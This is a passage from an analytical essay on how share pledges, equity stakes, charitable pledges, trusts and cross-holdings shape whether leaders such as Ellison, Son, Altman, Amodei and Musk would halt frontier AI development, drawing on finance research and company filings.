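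Dou and colleagues used a change in Taiwanese law to test whether pledging harms other shareholders. In 2011 Taiwan removed the voting rights from any shares an insider pledged beyond half of their holding. Insiders whose control was at risk reduced the pledged proportion of their shares by 24 percentage points. Over the next two years their companies' value relative to assets rose by up to 9.6% compared with similar companies. This is fairly strong evidence that heavy pledging lowers company value, because the new law, not the companies' own prospects, caused the reduction in pledging.

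Their evidence on crashes is weaker. In the 2008 crisis, shares fell an extra 21.6 percentage points at companies where insiders with large holdings had pledged most of their shares and then reduced their stakes. The insiders' sales may have pushed prices down, but larger price falls would also have forced insiders to sell more.

Fabisik found less harm among American chief executives. Those who borrowed for cash rarely lost their shares to margin calls, and their companies did not suffer unless the pledges were very large. When the proxy adviser ISS proposed in 2012 to oppose all pledging, shares in companies whose chief executives had pledged stock fell 0.11% to 0.40% relative to others, which suggests that investors did not want a complete ban. A month later, ISS limited its opposition to large pledges, and shares in companies with such pledges rose 0.5% to 1.0%. The average loan in the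 study was $65 million, so its results may not apply to founders who borrow billions. In *Firm financing through insider stock pledges*, Pan and Qian (2024) suggest that conditions in particular financial markets may explain the harm researchers found in Taiwan and the United States.

The effect of pledging on an executive's appetite for risk is less clear. Dou and colleagues found that companies spent less on research and equipment when insiders pledged more shares, particularly when those insiders controlled the company. They argue that these owners take fewer risks to avoid margin calls. Fabisik looked for the same pattern at American companies during industry downturns and did not find it.

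If pledging does make leaders cautious, they are cautious about the share price, and keeping it up may mean continuing to develop AI. Macquarie University's *Invited to post on Oxford Business Law Blog*, a summary of research on pledging, argues that insiders who face possible margin calls have a strong incentive to sustain share prices. *Share Pledges and Margin Call Pressure* proposes that controlling shareholders may have their companies buy back shares for this reason. A buyback uses company money to protect a personal loan, and a controlling founder could delay halting AI development for the same reason.

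It is hard to say whether building more AI data centres or fewer would protect Oracle's share price. The shares fell 11% in one day in December 2025 after the company reported a surge in spending on AI data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Drop Pressures Ellison After Warner Bros. Backstop Pledge* (2025). They also fell in November 2026, when investors feared that the industry would build fewer data centres.

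### Unpledged shares as a reserve

The best reason to doubt that pledges matter much is that the largest holders have plenty of unpledged shares. Son could use the 69% of his shares that he hasn't pledged as extra security. If he had borrowed 30% of the value of his pledged shares, the loan would equal only 9.3% of the value of his whole holding. With a trigger ratio of 50%, he could meet margin calls by pledging more shares until the price had fallen 81%. Without adding shares, he would face a forced sale after a 40% fall.

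This reply works well for Musk at Tesla, where the cap keeps ordinary borrowing small. It is weaker for someone who has already pledged more shares after a long fall, as Ellison may have done. Each additional pledge leaves the borrower with fewer unpledged shares and increases the number of voting shares the lender could take or sell. A lender may also refuse more of the same stock and insist on cash, especially if it expects the price to keep falling.

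### Loan terms that stay private

American companies report how many shares their executives have pledged, but usually not how much the executives have borrowed, from whom, or how far the share price would have to fall to trigger a margin call. Oninvest notes that a pledge may show only how much an executive could borrow. The count also covers a single date, and Fabisik points out that executives who end a pledge shortly before then may avoid disclosing it. Taiwanese companies, by contrast, must report each new, altered or repaid loan within five business days.

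Other filings sometimes name the lenders. Fortune (2019) reported from a Japanese filing that Son had pledged shares to 19 banks, including Credit Suisse and Julius Baer. The trigger levels on his loans remain private, according to Tech.az. His filing did not explain why he reduced his pledges in 2025. He may have repaid debt, or his lenders may have needed fewer shares as security after the price rose.

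An exact share count is of little use for estimating the effect of a halt without the loan size. If Ellison had borrowed $1 billion against the 67 million Oracle shares alone, and the trigger ratio was 50%, the price would have to fall 71% from its November 20 level to cause a margin call. If he had borrowed $3 billion, a 12% fall would be enough.

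## AI company leaders with little or no equity

If large shareholdings make a halt expensive for the people who could order one, an obvious remedy is to have a leader who owns few or no shares. Two of the leading AI developers have partly done this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has no direct stake in the company, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns less than 2% of his. The first two premises of the argument do not apply to a leader with no shares and no awards, because he would lose no money on either in a halt, though he may still have other reasons to continue development.

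### Sam Altman's missing stake

Altman takes a small salary and has no direct equity in OpenAI. In September 2024, when the company was planning to become a more conventional business, Bloomberg reported that it was considering giving him 7%. The stake would have been worth about $10 billion at the $150 billion valuation at which OpenAI was then raising money. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* that Altman told staff there were no plans to give him a "giant equity stake". He and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, also said that investors were concerned that he had no stake. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, said that directors had discussed whether equity for Altman would benefit the company and its mission, but had not discussed figures or made a decision.

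No grant appears to have been reported between then and early December 2026. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), 7% of the company would be worth $87.5 billion, or somewhat less after allowing for the shares OpenAI has issued to new investors. If a six-month halt cut OpenAI's value by 5% to 20%, the range assumed earlier for a company that stops alone, Altman would have lost between $4 billion and $18 billion on a 7% stake. Without that stake, he would lose almost nothing on OpenAI shares.

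Sam Altman regrets having no equity in OpenAI, according to a Vanity Fair interview published in October 2026 and summarized in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026). He said his only exposure was a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old investment by the start-up backer Y Combinator. He called going without equity a mistake, because most people do not think that way, and "weirdly, this big trust-destroying thing". He said money used to motivate him strongly, but there is no more "stuff" he wants, so he wishes he had taken the stock. When asked whether he did the job for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true". He also said he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world, and to leave a mark.

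In the same interview, Altman promised that OpenAI would put its mission ahead of its share price once it went public. If the price fell, he said, "then it falls". Mark Zuckerberg, who holds $222 billion in Meta stock, would risk a large personal loss by making the same promise. Altman would lose very little, so the promise is easier for him to keep, but it also involves little financial sacrifice.

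### Dario Amodei's $21 billion

Before Anthropic listed its shares, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cited a report that Amodei owned about 2% of the company, one of the smallest stakes in recent decades for a founder-CEO taking a company public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, uses the ownership table in the October 2026 prospectus to calculate a smaller stake of about 240.6 million shares, or 1.4% of the company after counting the shares that options and convertible debt could create. The other six co-founders have almost identical stakes.

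Dario Amodei's pay is modest by comparison. Anthropic's prospectus lists a 2025 salary of $654,167 and total pay of $17,958,298, mostly in stock and options, according to Dina (2026), *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*. The total includes $2,745,874 that Anthropic spent on his personal security. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026) reports that his salary doubled to $1.4 million in July 2026. The board also promised him more restricted stock units this year, some tied to his staying at the company and some to its stock market listing.

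Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on November 18, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). They closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 two trading days later (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). At $87.64, Amodei's 240.6 million shares were worth about $21 billion. That figure is probably a little high, because the count includes some options he would have to pay to exercise. The prospectus also named all seven founders as sellers in the offering without giving amounts, so he may now own fewer shares.

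Under the earlier assumptions, halting Anthropic alone for six months would cost him between $1.1 billion and $4.2 billion. This is about a tenth of Zuckerberg's estimated loss from a halt at Meta, but more than 50 times Satya Nadella's estimated loss from a halt at Microsoft.

Amodei's stake in Anthropic is small compared with that of the founder in the earlier example, who owns a fifth of the shares. For every $10 billion that a halt takes off their company's value, Amodei loses about $140 million and that founder loses $2 billion. Amodei's moral concerns would therefore have a much smaller financial incentive to outweigh. But if nearly all his wealth is in Anthropic, a 20% fall in the shares still takes nearly 20% of it. He also cannot quickly reduce this risk by selling, because the founders agreed not to sell some of their shares for up to a year after the offering.

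In January 2026, Amodei and his six co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Amodei warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", according to *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026). If he kept a fifth of his shares, a unilateral halt would cost him between $0.2 billion and $0.8 billion. The seven pledges together were worth $112 billion at the offering price. However, the prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and Canelakes notes that the founders have not settled when they will give, how much, or to whom.

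### What makes a mission claim credible

A leader's claim to put a mission before money is credible if making it requires a sacrifice and going back on it would bring a heavy penalty. If no sacrifice were required, a leader who cared only about money would make the claim too, since it might help to attract staff or win over regulators. The penalty matters because temptations grow. Someone who sincerely gave up $10 billion in 2024 could face a choice worth $80 billion two years later. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, who told the Associated Press that the real test for Anthropic comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

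| Device | Cost of adopting it | Cost of abandoning it |
|---|---|---|
| No equity | Potentially tens of billions of dollars | Some embarrassment, in return for a large grant |
| A small stake | Hard to separate from the ordinary cost of raising money | Low, since the board can grant more shares |
| A revocable pledge to donate | Almost nothing until the shares change hands | Damage to the donor's reputation |
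| Trustees with no financial interest | Loss of control over who sits on most of the board | A fight with the trustees, which founders and staff could win together |

A leader who goes without equity gives up money, although OpenAI's board never made Altman a firm offer that he could refuse. But turning down shares shows only that a leader has little interest in money, and someone who wanted power above all could do the same. People who see a leader pass up billions look for another motive and may find one that worries them more, which may explain why Altman's lack of equity destroyed trust instead of building it.

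Amodei's small stake in Anthropic is weak evidence of what he cares about. Seven founders who divide a company evenly and then sell shares to raise money will all end up with small stakes, whatever their motives, and Mowshowitz puts the amount Anthropic has raised at $141 billion.

The founders give up little by pledging to donate until they act on the pledge. Fore notes that critics complain many billionaires who signed the Giving Pledge, an earlier promise to donate most of their wealth, have not followed through. Breaking their own pledge would embarrass the founders, particularly now that charities are preparing for the money, as ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes. The founders could make the pledge much more credible by irrevocably giving the shares to charities that then sold them. Once the charities sold the shares, the gift's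 value would no longer depend on whether Anthropic kept growing.

### Trustees who own no shares

The fourth device gives power to people outside the company who have no money at stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust as "financially disinterested". The company wants them to act independently and to know about fields such as AI safety, public policy and national security. The trust holds a special class of stock that carries no right to profits but generally lets the trustees elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board.

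To halt development, the trustees would have to elect directors willing to order it, and those directors would then have to overrule or replace Amodei. He sits on the board, and his sister Daniela, who owns about as many shares as he does, chairs it. The company could also release a dangerous model before the trustees finished replacing directors.

The law would give Anthropic's directors some protection if they ordered a halt. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Twitter. Its directors could not have rejected Elon Musk's very high offer merely because they thought he was the wrong owner, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation might have had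 to consider more than the price. But experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure public benefit, so its directors could probably also defend continuing development.

Of the four devices, the trust comes closest to passing both parts of the test. The company gave up real power to create it, and a trustee with no shares has no financial reason to keep development going. However, Mowshowitz points out that the founders, who have their own voting share, can overrule the trust if employees side with them. A halt would reduce the wealth of both groups. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Disinterested trustees might still fail to recognize a danger in time.

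OpenAI's arrangement is different, because the nonprofit that controls it is heavily exposed to its value. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation nearly $17 billion. Its directors would not lose that money themselves, but they would have less to spend on the foundation's work. This should hardly matter to them at present, because the foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025 and could continue at that rate for more than 3,000 years even after losing $17 billion.

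### Power and outside investments

A leader without shares still gets other rewards from the job, and Altman has named some of them. A halt threatens these too. If OpenAI stopped and a rival overtook it, he would no longer have the most impactful job in the world, and he would be less likely to have the lasting influence he wants. He might also think the world was safer with OpenAI in the lead, a belief that would be convenient for him if he enjoys leading.

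A leader with both money and power at stake has more reason to continue AI development than one with only power at stake. Wanting a place in history can also be a reason to stop, since a leader may fear being remembered for a catastrophe. That fear has little effect when the leader thinks a catastrophe is unlikely or expects others to share the blame.

A leader who owns no part of the company he runs may still have large investments elsewhere that rise and fall with AI, as Altman does. A company could require its chief executive to sell such investments or at least disclose them. Otherwise, outsiders can infer little from his lack of equity about how much money he would lose if AI development halted.

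### A donor who wants more to give

A founder who plans to give shares away can still care about their price. They may hate to see a planned $17 billion donation shrink to $14 billion, and could feel more justified in protecting it than in protecting a personal fortune.

Anthropic's charitable giving depends partly on its growth. The company put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, into its own charitable fund. Canelakes reports that the board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a set baseline, which is reportedly the $83 offering price. The next addition would come at about $124.50 a share and be worth roughly $45 billion. If a halt kept the price below that level, the fund would not receive the addition, much as an executive who misses a market-value milestone does not receive a tranche. Staff who donate shares have a similar reason to want a high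 price, because Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one they pledge.

The reply is that a sincere donor should also care about the harm. In the earlier example, a halt costs shareholders $10 billion and prevents $30 billion of harm to other people. The seven founders own about 10% of Anthropic and have pledged 80% of that, so the halt would reduce their giving by $0.8 billion. To prefer continuing, they would have to believe that a dollar of their giving does nearly 40 times as much good as preventing a dollar of harm. That is a demanding assumption, though not an absurd one for gifts to very poor people. The reply is weaker when the harm is uncertain, because the loss to charity is easy to calculate and founders can persuade themselves that the danger is small.

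### Staff and investors

A chief executive with no equity still works mostly with people who have it. OpenAI's stock pay averages $1.5 million per worker, as Fore also reported, and Anthropic let staff sell only 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. These employees would lose money in a halt, and they could argue against it, leave, or understate the risks to the chief executive. A leader without shares can judge their advice without worrying about his own fortune, but this helps only if he can withstand their pressure, and he may depend more on the goodwill of those who own them.

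Investors can also reasonably object that a chief executive without equity bears none of the financial loss when he wastes their money or the share price falls. He doesn't share the financial cost of a disaster either, which gives him one less reason to be careful. Directors can still dismiss him, but OpenAI's experience suggests that this is hard. Its board removed Altman in November 2023, and he soon returned, although he owned no shares.

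Some loss of investor discipline is desirable when a company is deciding on a safety halt, however, because shareholders can gain from continued development while everyone else loses. The complaint about waste still applies to ordinary business decisions, which are far more common than halts. A company whose chief executive has no equity therefore needs directors who will watch costs closely and still support an expensive halt.

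Altman's and Amodei's statements so far do not suggest that the size of a leader's stake makes much difference. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine OpenAI's pace, and that the company is ready to grow more slowly than it could. Amodei has $21 billion in shares and Altman has none, yet both backed an industry-wide slowdown in September, and neither is known to have ordered a long halt at his own company. Two leaders are too few to isolate the effect of money, but fear of losing to a rival would explain why their positions are the same.

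## Leaders with stakes in several AI companies

A leader who owns little or none of the company he runs can still lose money in a halt if he has invested in its suppliers. A leader who owns part of a rival can recover some of his losses, because the rival may take the customers his own company gives up.

### Rivals and suppliers

Suppose a leader runs company A and also owns part of company B. Halting A costs him

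*a* × *L* − *b* × *G*,

where *a* and *b* are the fractions of A and B that he owns, *L* is the value A loses and *G* is the value B gains. If the halt hurts B, *G* is negative and his loss is larger.

The table assumes that he owns 20% of A and 10% of B.

| Event | Change in A's value | Change in B's value | Leader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halts and B, a rival, continues | −$50bn | +$30bn | $10bn − $3bn = $7bn |
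| A halts and B, which sells A computing, loses orders | −$50bn | −$20bn | $10bn + $2bn = $12bn |
| A and B are rivals and pause together | −$30bn | −$30bn | $6bn + $3bn = $9bn |

If he held no shares in B, he would lose $10 billion by halting alone and $6 billion in a joint pause, so he would prefer the joint pause. With his stake in the rival, he would lose $7 billion by halting alone and $9 billion in a joint pause, so he would prefer to halt alone.

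If he owned more than a third of the rival, he would make money by halting A, even if A's programme were safe. His decision to halt would therefore be poor evidence that he had found a danger.

### Musk's shares in Tesla and SpaceX

Elon Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX, which owns xAI. He holds roughly 20% of Tesla and 45% of SpaceX, according to Gerut (2026) in *Elon Musk says Tesla and SpaceX are weighing a $3.5 trillion merger*, though these percentages probably include options and award shares he hasn't earned. A merger would have left him with a stake in one company instead of two, but Betz (2026) reported on December 7, in *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement*, that the talks ended because the two companies' committees could not agree on valuation and other key terms.

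The earlier estimate that Musk would lose $33 billion by halting Grok was based on a 5% fall in SpaceX's shares and no change in Tesla's. With the same fall in SpaceX's shares, he would lose about $42 billion if Tesla's shares also fell 5%, and about $24 billion if they rose 5%.

Tesla has several ties to xAI that would make its shares fall if xAI halted AI development. In November 2025, Tesla shareholders voted on a nonbinding proposal to invest in xAI. About 1.06 billion shares voted for it and 916 million against, but it failed because Tesla's bylaws count abstentions, which totaled another 473 million shares, as votes against. *‘Tap dancing through a minefield’* (Occhino, 2026) reports that Tesla announced a $2 billion investment two months later anyway. That investment is now a stake in SpaceX. EV Magazine's *Tesla Reveals 73M in Transactions With Musk's Companies* reports that Tesla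 also earned $430.1 million from xAI in 2025, mostly by selling it Megapack batteries.

These sums are small for Tesla: the sales were less than half a percent of its revenue, and a 20% fall in SpaceX's shares would reduce its $2 billion stake by roughly $400 million. Tesla's cars use Grok as a voice assistant, but Tesla trains its own driving software, so a halt at xAI would not necessarily stop its robotaxis. The companies' joint projects could be hurt more. Musk told investors in October that the two companies were collaborating on AI software, chip design and robotics, and they are planning a chip plant together called Terafab. If investors took a halt at xAI as a sign that this work would slow down, Tesla's shares could fall much further than its direct losses would justify.

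A shareholder lawsuit gives a reason to expect the opposite. In June 2024 the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and other Tesla shareholders sued Musk and Tesla's board on the company's behalf. They claimed that xAI was a competitor that drained Tesla of talent and resources, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024). Quartz reported that they also alleged Musk had moved important AI staff to xAI and redirected Nvidia chips meant for Tesla. Their complaint put the number of employees who moved at 11 or more, according to Basenor's *xAI-Tesla 'Digital Optimus' Deal Could Sink Musk in Court*. The shareholders wanted the court to make Musk hand his xAI stake to Tesla. If they were right about the staff and chips, halting xAI could free both for Tesla and raise its share price.

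Musk could stop a programme at SpaceX and restart it at Tesla with the same people and equipment. That would be good for Tesla's shareholders but could defeat the purpose of the halt.

The suit may never establish whether the allegations are true. In April 2026 a judge dismissed the last Tesla investor suits in Delaware, in effect sending them to Texas, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026). Texas lets companies restrict suits that shareholders bring on a company's behalf.

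### Anthropic's payments to SpaceX

Musk also earns money from Anthropic, a direct competitor of Grok. Under a May computing deal, Anthropic was to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice. Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's prospectus, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) also describes the deal.

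The companies have since agreed to a much larger deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article comparing their filings, reports the new terms from Anthropic's October prospectus. Anthropic will pay up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029. Payments will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, after which the 90-day rule applies.

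SpaceX's revenue averaged $4.9 billion a month in the third quarter, and 34.5% of it came from an unnamed customer that Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. Another AI developer, Reflection AI, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by late November, renting computing to those two companies brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue.

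With this income, Musk would lose less money by halting Grok, because SpaceX could rent out the spare chips, and Anthropic would need more of them if Grok's users moved to Claude. According to Udinmwen, Musk has warned that renting out computing might be more profitable than developing new AI, and has told engineers they could be fired for wasting chips. He might therefore cut back Grok for purely commercial reasons. SpaceX first rented computing to Anthropic partly because it had struggled to connect its Colossus 1 data centre to its others, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

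The effect on Musk of a halt at Anthropic would depend on what Anthropic stopped doing. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the original deal was mainly for running Claude for subscribers. Anthropic could therefore stop training new models and still need most of the capacity from that deal. If it withdrew Claude from use, it would have little reason to renew or extend the deal, and could give notice once the fixed periods ended.

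SpaceX might then find another customer. In June its lawyers told the SEC that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier computing was scarce. The lawyers had an incentive to argue this, because SpaceX would have to publicly file any contract on which it substantially depended. But the claim is plausible while other developers keep growing. In an industry-wide pause, Musk could lose Anthropic's payments and have no other customer to replace them.

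From 2027 SpaceX can also end the agreements on 90 days' notice, which gives Musk some power to slow Anthropic down. Ending them would cost SpaceX up to $3.1 billion a month until it found new customers, so Musk would have a financial reason to keep supplying Anthropic even if he came to think Claude was dangerous.

### Altman's outside investments

Sam Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, so *a* is zero in the formula and only his other investments count. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation into those investments. He has stakes in hundreds of start-ups, some of which have made deals with OpenAI, and he has pledged start-up shares as collateral for a credit line with JPMorgan.

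Sam Altman's investment in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, is the most relevant to a halt. He has owned shares since 2014, and they make up a significant part of his wealth. He proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of around $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. He was recused from the formal decision, but his support for the deal made some employees uneasy, and OpenAI declined to invest.

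OpenAI signed an agreement that lets it buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035. Helion has cited this agreement to prospective investors, so Altman can benefit from OpenAI's expected growth through his stake in Helion, without owning any of OpenAI. As an illustration, suppose he owns 10% of Helion and it is worth $15 billion, the valuation it later sought. If a long slowdown in AI made investors doubt that OpenAI would need the power, and Helion's value fell by 20%, he would lose $300 million.

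A six-month halt at OpenAI would probably affect Helion much less than a long slowdown would. Helion has not yet shown that it can supply the power, and OpenAI has only a right to buy that power, with years left to decide. Altman's Helion shares therefore give him a stronger reason to resist a long slowdown than a short halt.

Other investments could create similar conflicts. Altman proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket company in which his husband had invested through their family office. People close to OpenAI said talks about the deal were no longer active. OpenAI also backed Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman helped found but owns no equity in.

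The board that removed Altman in 2023 was uneasy about how little it knew about his start-up investments. The next board tightened the conflict-of-interest policies but never published the details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which investments he must disclose before OpenAI decides whether to halt AI development, or whether he would have to recuse himself from the decision.

### Divided loyalty and softer rivalry

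These cases support the view that a leader with several stakes cannot be equally loyal to each company. If Musk halts Grok and Tesla gains its engineers, SpaceX's other shareholders bear a loss, while he recovers part of his through his Tesla stake. If he keeps Grok running because Tesla needs it, SpaceX pays for a programme it might have been better off stopping.

On the more hopeful view, owning part of a rival makes a leader less eager to beat it. Suppose A and B have agreed to pause, and A could gain $30 billion by secretly resuming, which would cost B $25 billion. A leader with 20% of A alone would gain $6 billion from cheating, but one with 20% of both companies would gain only $1 billion. B therefore has less reason to fear that A will break the agreement if A's leader owns shares in both. AI leaders said in September that they could not safely slow down alone, which suggests that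 distrust of rivals is a large part of the problem.

Economists have studied a weaker form of shared ownership, in which large investment funds own shares in many competing companies. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this affects competition through managers' pay. An owner of one company wants its manager to cut costs and sell more, even if rivals lose money. An owner of several rivals gains less from that, and so prefers pay that depends less on the company's performance. With weaker incentives, managers do less to cut costs, and prices can stay higher. The paper's 2021 version emphasizes that none of this requires companies to coordinate or even to know what their shareholders want.

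Consistent with the theory, managers' wealth depended less on performance when their companies had more common ownership. An earlier version of *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* used a mutual fund trading scandal to test whether ownership caused the difference. The scandal changed who owned the companies for reasons largely unrelated to managers' pay, so the test provides stronger evidence of causation than a simple correlation would.

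Critics dispute how much common ownership affects competition. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, re-examined well-known evidence that common ownership raises ticket prices and attributed the correlation to airlines' market shares rather than their ownership. Hemphill and Kahan (2020), in *The Strategies of Anticompetitive Common Ownership*, argued that most of the proposed ways for funds to weaken competition are implausible or lack good evidence.

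Even if the pay finding is right, it applies poorly to founders. Funds might favour weaker incentives at Alphabet or Microsoft, so a hired chief executive would lose less money from a halt, but they have far less influence at SpaceX, where Musk controls the votes and the board has given him enormous awards. Funds that own the whole industry would also welcome an end to wasteful spending on beating rivals, but they would lose from a pause that reduced the industry's total profits. In the example above, if the pause cost each company $30 billion, the owner of both would lose $12 billion, twice as much as the owner of A alone.

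Shared ownership is therefore most likely to help once companies are willing to pause and mainly fear that others will cheat. Musk's income from Anthropic provides little of this benefit because it depends on how much computing Anthropic buys, which a pause could reduce.

### What conflict rules require before a halt

A director or chief executive of several companies owes each one a separate duty of loyalty. When Musk decides whether SpaceX should halt Grok, he has to consider what is good for SpaceX and ignore what Tesla would gain or lose.

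The procedures for handling conflicts of interest are clearest for deals between companies. Texas law, which applies because both of Musk's companies are incorporated there, generally protects a deal with a director's other company if disinterested directors or shareholders approve it knowing the relevant facts, or if the deal is fair. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla said its 2025 transactions with Musk's companies were on terms available to outsiders and that its audit committee had reviewed them. In the merger talks, Musk described himself as a "conflicted party" and stayed out of the committees' discussions.

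A halt is usually an internal decision with no contract between the two companies, so these procedures may not apply automatically, but the duty of loyalty still does. A careful leader would disclose his other holdings and let directors without such holdings decide, or at least review the decision. If the danger were urgent, he could stop the system first and ask them to review the halt within days.

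Such directors can be hard to find. Ira Ehrenpreis chairs the committees that set pay at both Tesla and SpaceX, so he too has duties to both companies. SpaceX also uses an exemption that lets it operate without a majority of independent directors.

Conflicts of interest can also make a halt legally riskier. Courts generally defer to a business decision that directors make in good faith, but they examine it more closely if the person behind it had something to gain elsewhere. A shareholder could accuse Musk of halting Grok to benefit Tesla, even if he did it for safety reasons. Such a claim poses little risk to him at SpaceX, because the company's charter sends shareholder claims to arbitration and lets only investors with at least 3% of the stock sue on the company's behalf. A 3% stake was worth about $54 billion at the November 30 price.

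These rules protect companies and their shareholders but give people outside the company no right to demand a halt. Disinterested directors at SpaceX could satisfy every conflict rule and still leave a dangerous system running if they judged that continuing was best for the company.

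## Evidence that pay changes executives' decisions

The argument's third premise is that leaders decide differently when halting an AI programme would lose them billions. This needs evidence, because a leader might order the halt anyway. Economists have tested versions of the premise at ordinary companies for decades. Comparing companies that pay in different ways would prove little, because a board that wants bold projects may grant options to encourage them, and a bold executive may choose a company that pays in options. Options and risk-taking would then go together even if options had no effect. The better studies look for changes in pay, or in a company's circumstances, that nobody timed to suit the decision being studied.

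None of these studies covers a leader deciding whether to halt a frontier AI programme. The closest comparisons involve toxic chemicals, product recalls, weak drugs and failing banks.

### Why options and shares can have opposite effects

Options can increase an executive's appetite for risk because the holder gets the gains from a gamble but avoids some of the losses. Economists call this the convexity effect. Options also magnify changes in the share price, and this magnification effect discourages risk. If the share price has risen to $300, an option to buy at $100 is worth $200 at expiry, and a fall of one-third in the share price would halve that value. A risk-averse executive with most of their wealth in such options has good reason to avoid gambles. Ordinary shares also expose their owner to the full loss, so a large shareholding can make a cautious person more cautious.

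In the earlier example, a halt cuts the share price by 10% and a disaster would cut it by 80%. The table shows how likely the disaster must be before a halt is in the leader's financial interest, assuming the shares start at $100 and the halt removes all danger of the disaster.

| What the leader holds | Attitude to risk | Halting pays if the chance of disaster exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Options to buy at $80, about to expire | Cares only about the average result | 50% |
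| Shares | Cares only about the average result | 12.5% |
| Shares, and no other wealth | Wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth | 6.5% |

Halting cuts the value of the options from $20 to $10, and a disaster can cut it by only $10 more. The option holder therefore gains from halting only if a disaster is more likely than not. For the cautious shareholder in the last row, the threshold is a 6.5% chance of disaster, or ln(0.9) / ln(0.2).

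On these numbers, a leader with shares would halt much sooner than a leader with options, but only because the disaster hurts the company, not just people who own no shares.

### Options and financial risk

Many boards plan option grants several years ahead. Under a fixed-value plan, a chief executive receives options worth the same amount each year of a cycle, which usually lasts two years, and the value tends to jump when a new cycle begins. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, predicted the year of each jump from the length of the previous cycle, so an executive who negotiated an early rise could not distort the result. Option grants grew about 15% more in the predicted years than in other years.

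Shue and Townsend also studied fixed-number plans, which give an executive the same number of options each year. Those grants become more valuable when share prices across the industry rise, which the executive doesn't control. The comparison group was executives on fixed-value plans, whose grants do not gain value this way.

Both methods gave similar results for chief executives of S&P 1500 companies between 1992 and 2010. A 10% larger grant of new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%, which would take a typical volatility of 29% a year to about 30%. Nearly half of the increase came from extra borrowing. The effect on investment was not statistically significant, so the results are good evidence that options led executives to borrow more, but little evidence that they chose riskier projects. The effect on volatility seemed twice as large in finance and high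 technology, but the samples were too small to establish the difference.

These results describe the effects of moderate increases in ordinary option pay. Shue and Townsend warn that very large grants may lead a cautious executive whose wealth is mostly in the company to take less risk. Musk's 2025 Tesla award is enormous and works much like an option, so we cannot tell from their estimate whether it makes him more or less willing to take risks.

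*CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* studies companies that reduced option pay after an accounting change and finds that they moved into safer lines of business. It also cites contrary evidence from Armstrong and Vashishtha (2012), who found that options encourage executives to take more market-wide risk, which they can hedge, but not more company-specific risk. A dangerous AI model is mostly a company-specific risk for its developer, so if Armstrong and Vashishtha are right, options do less to encourage releasing one than the other studies imply.

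### Learning that a product is dangerous

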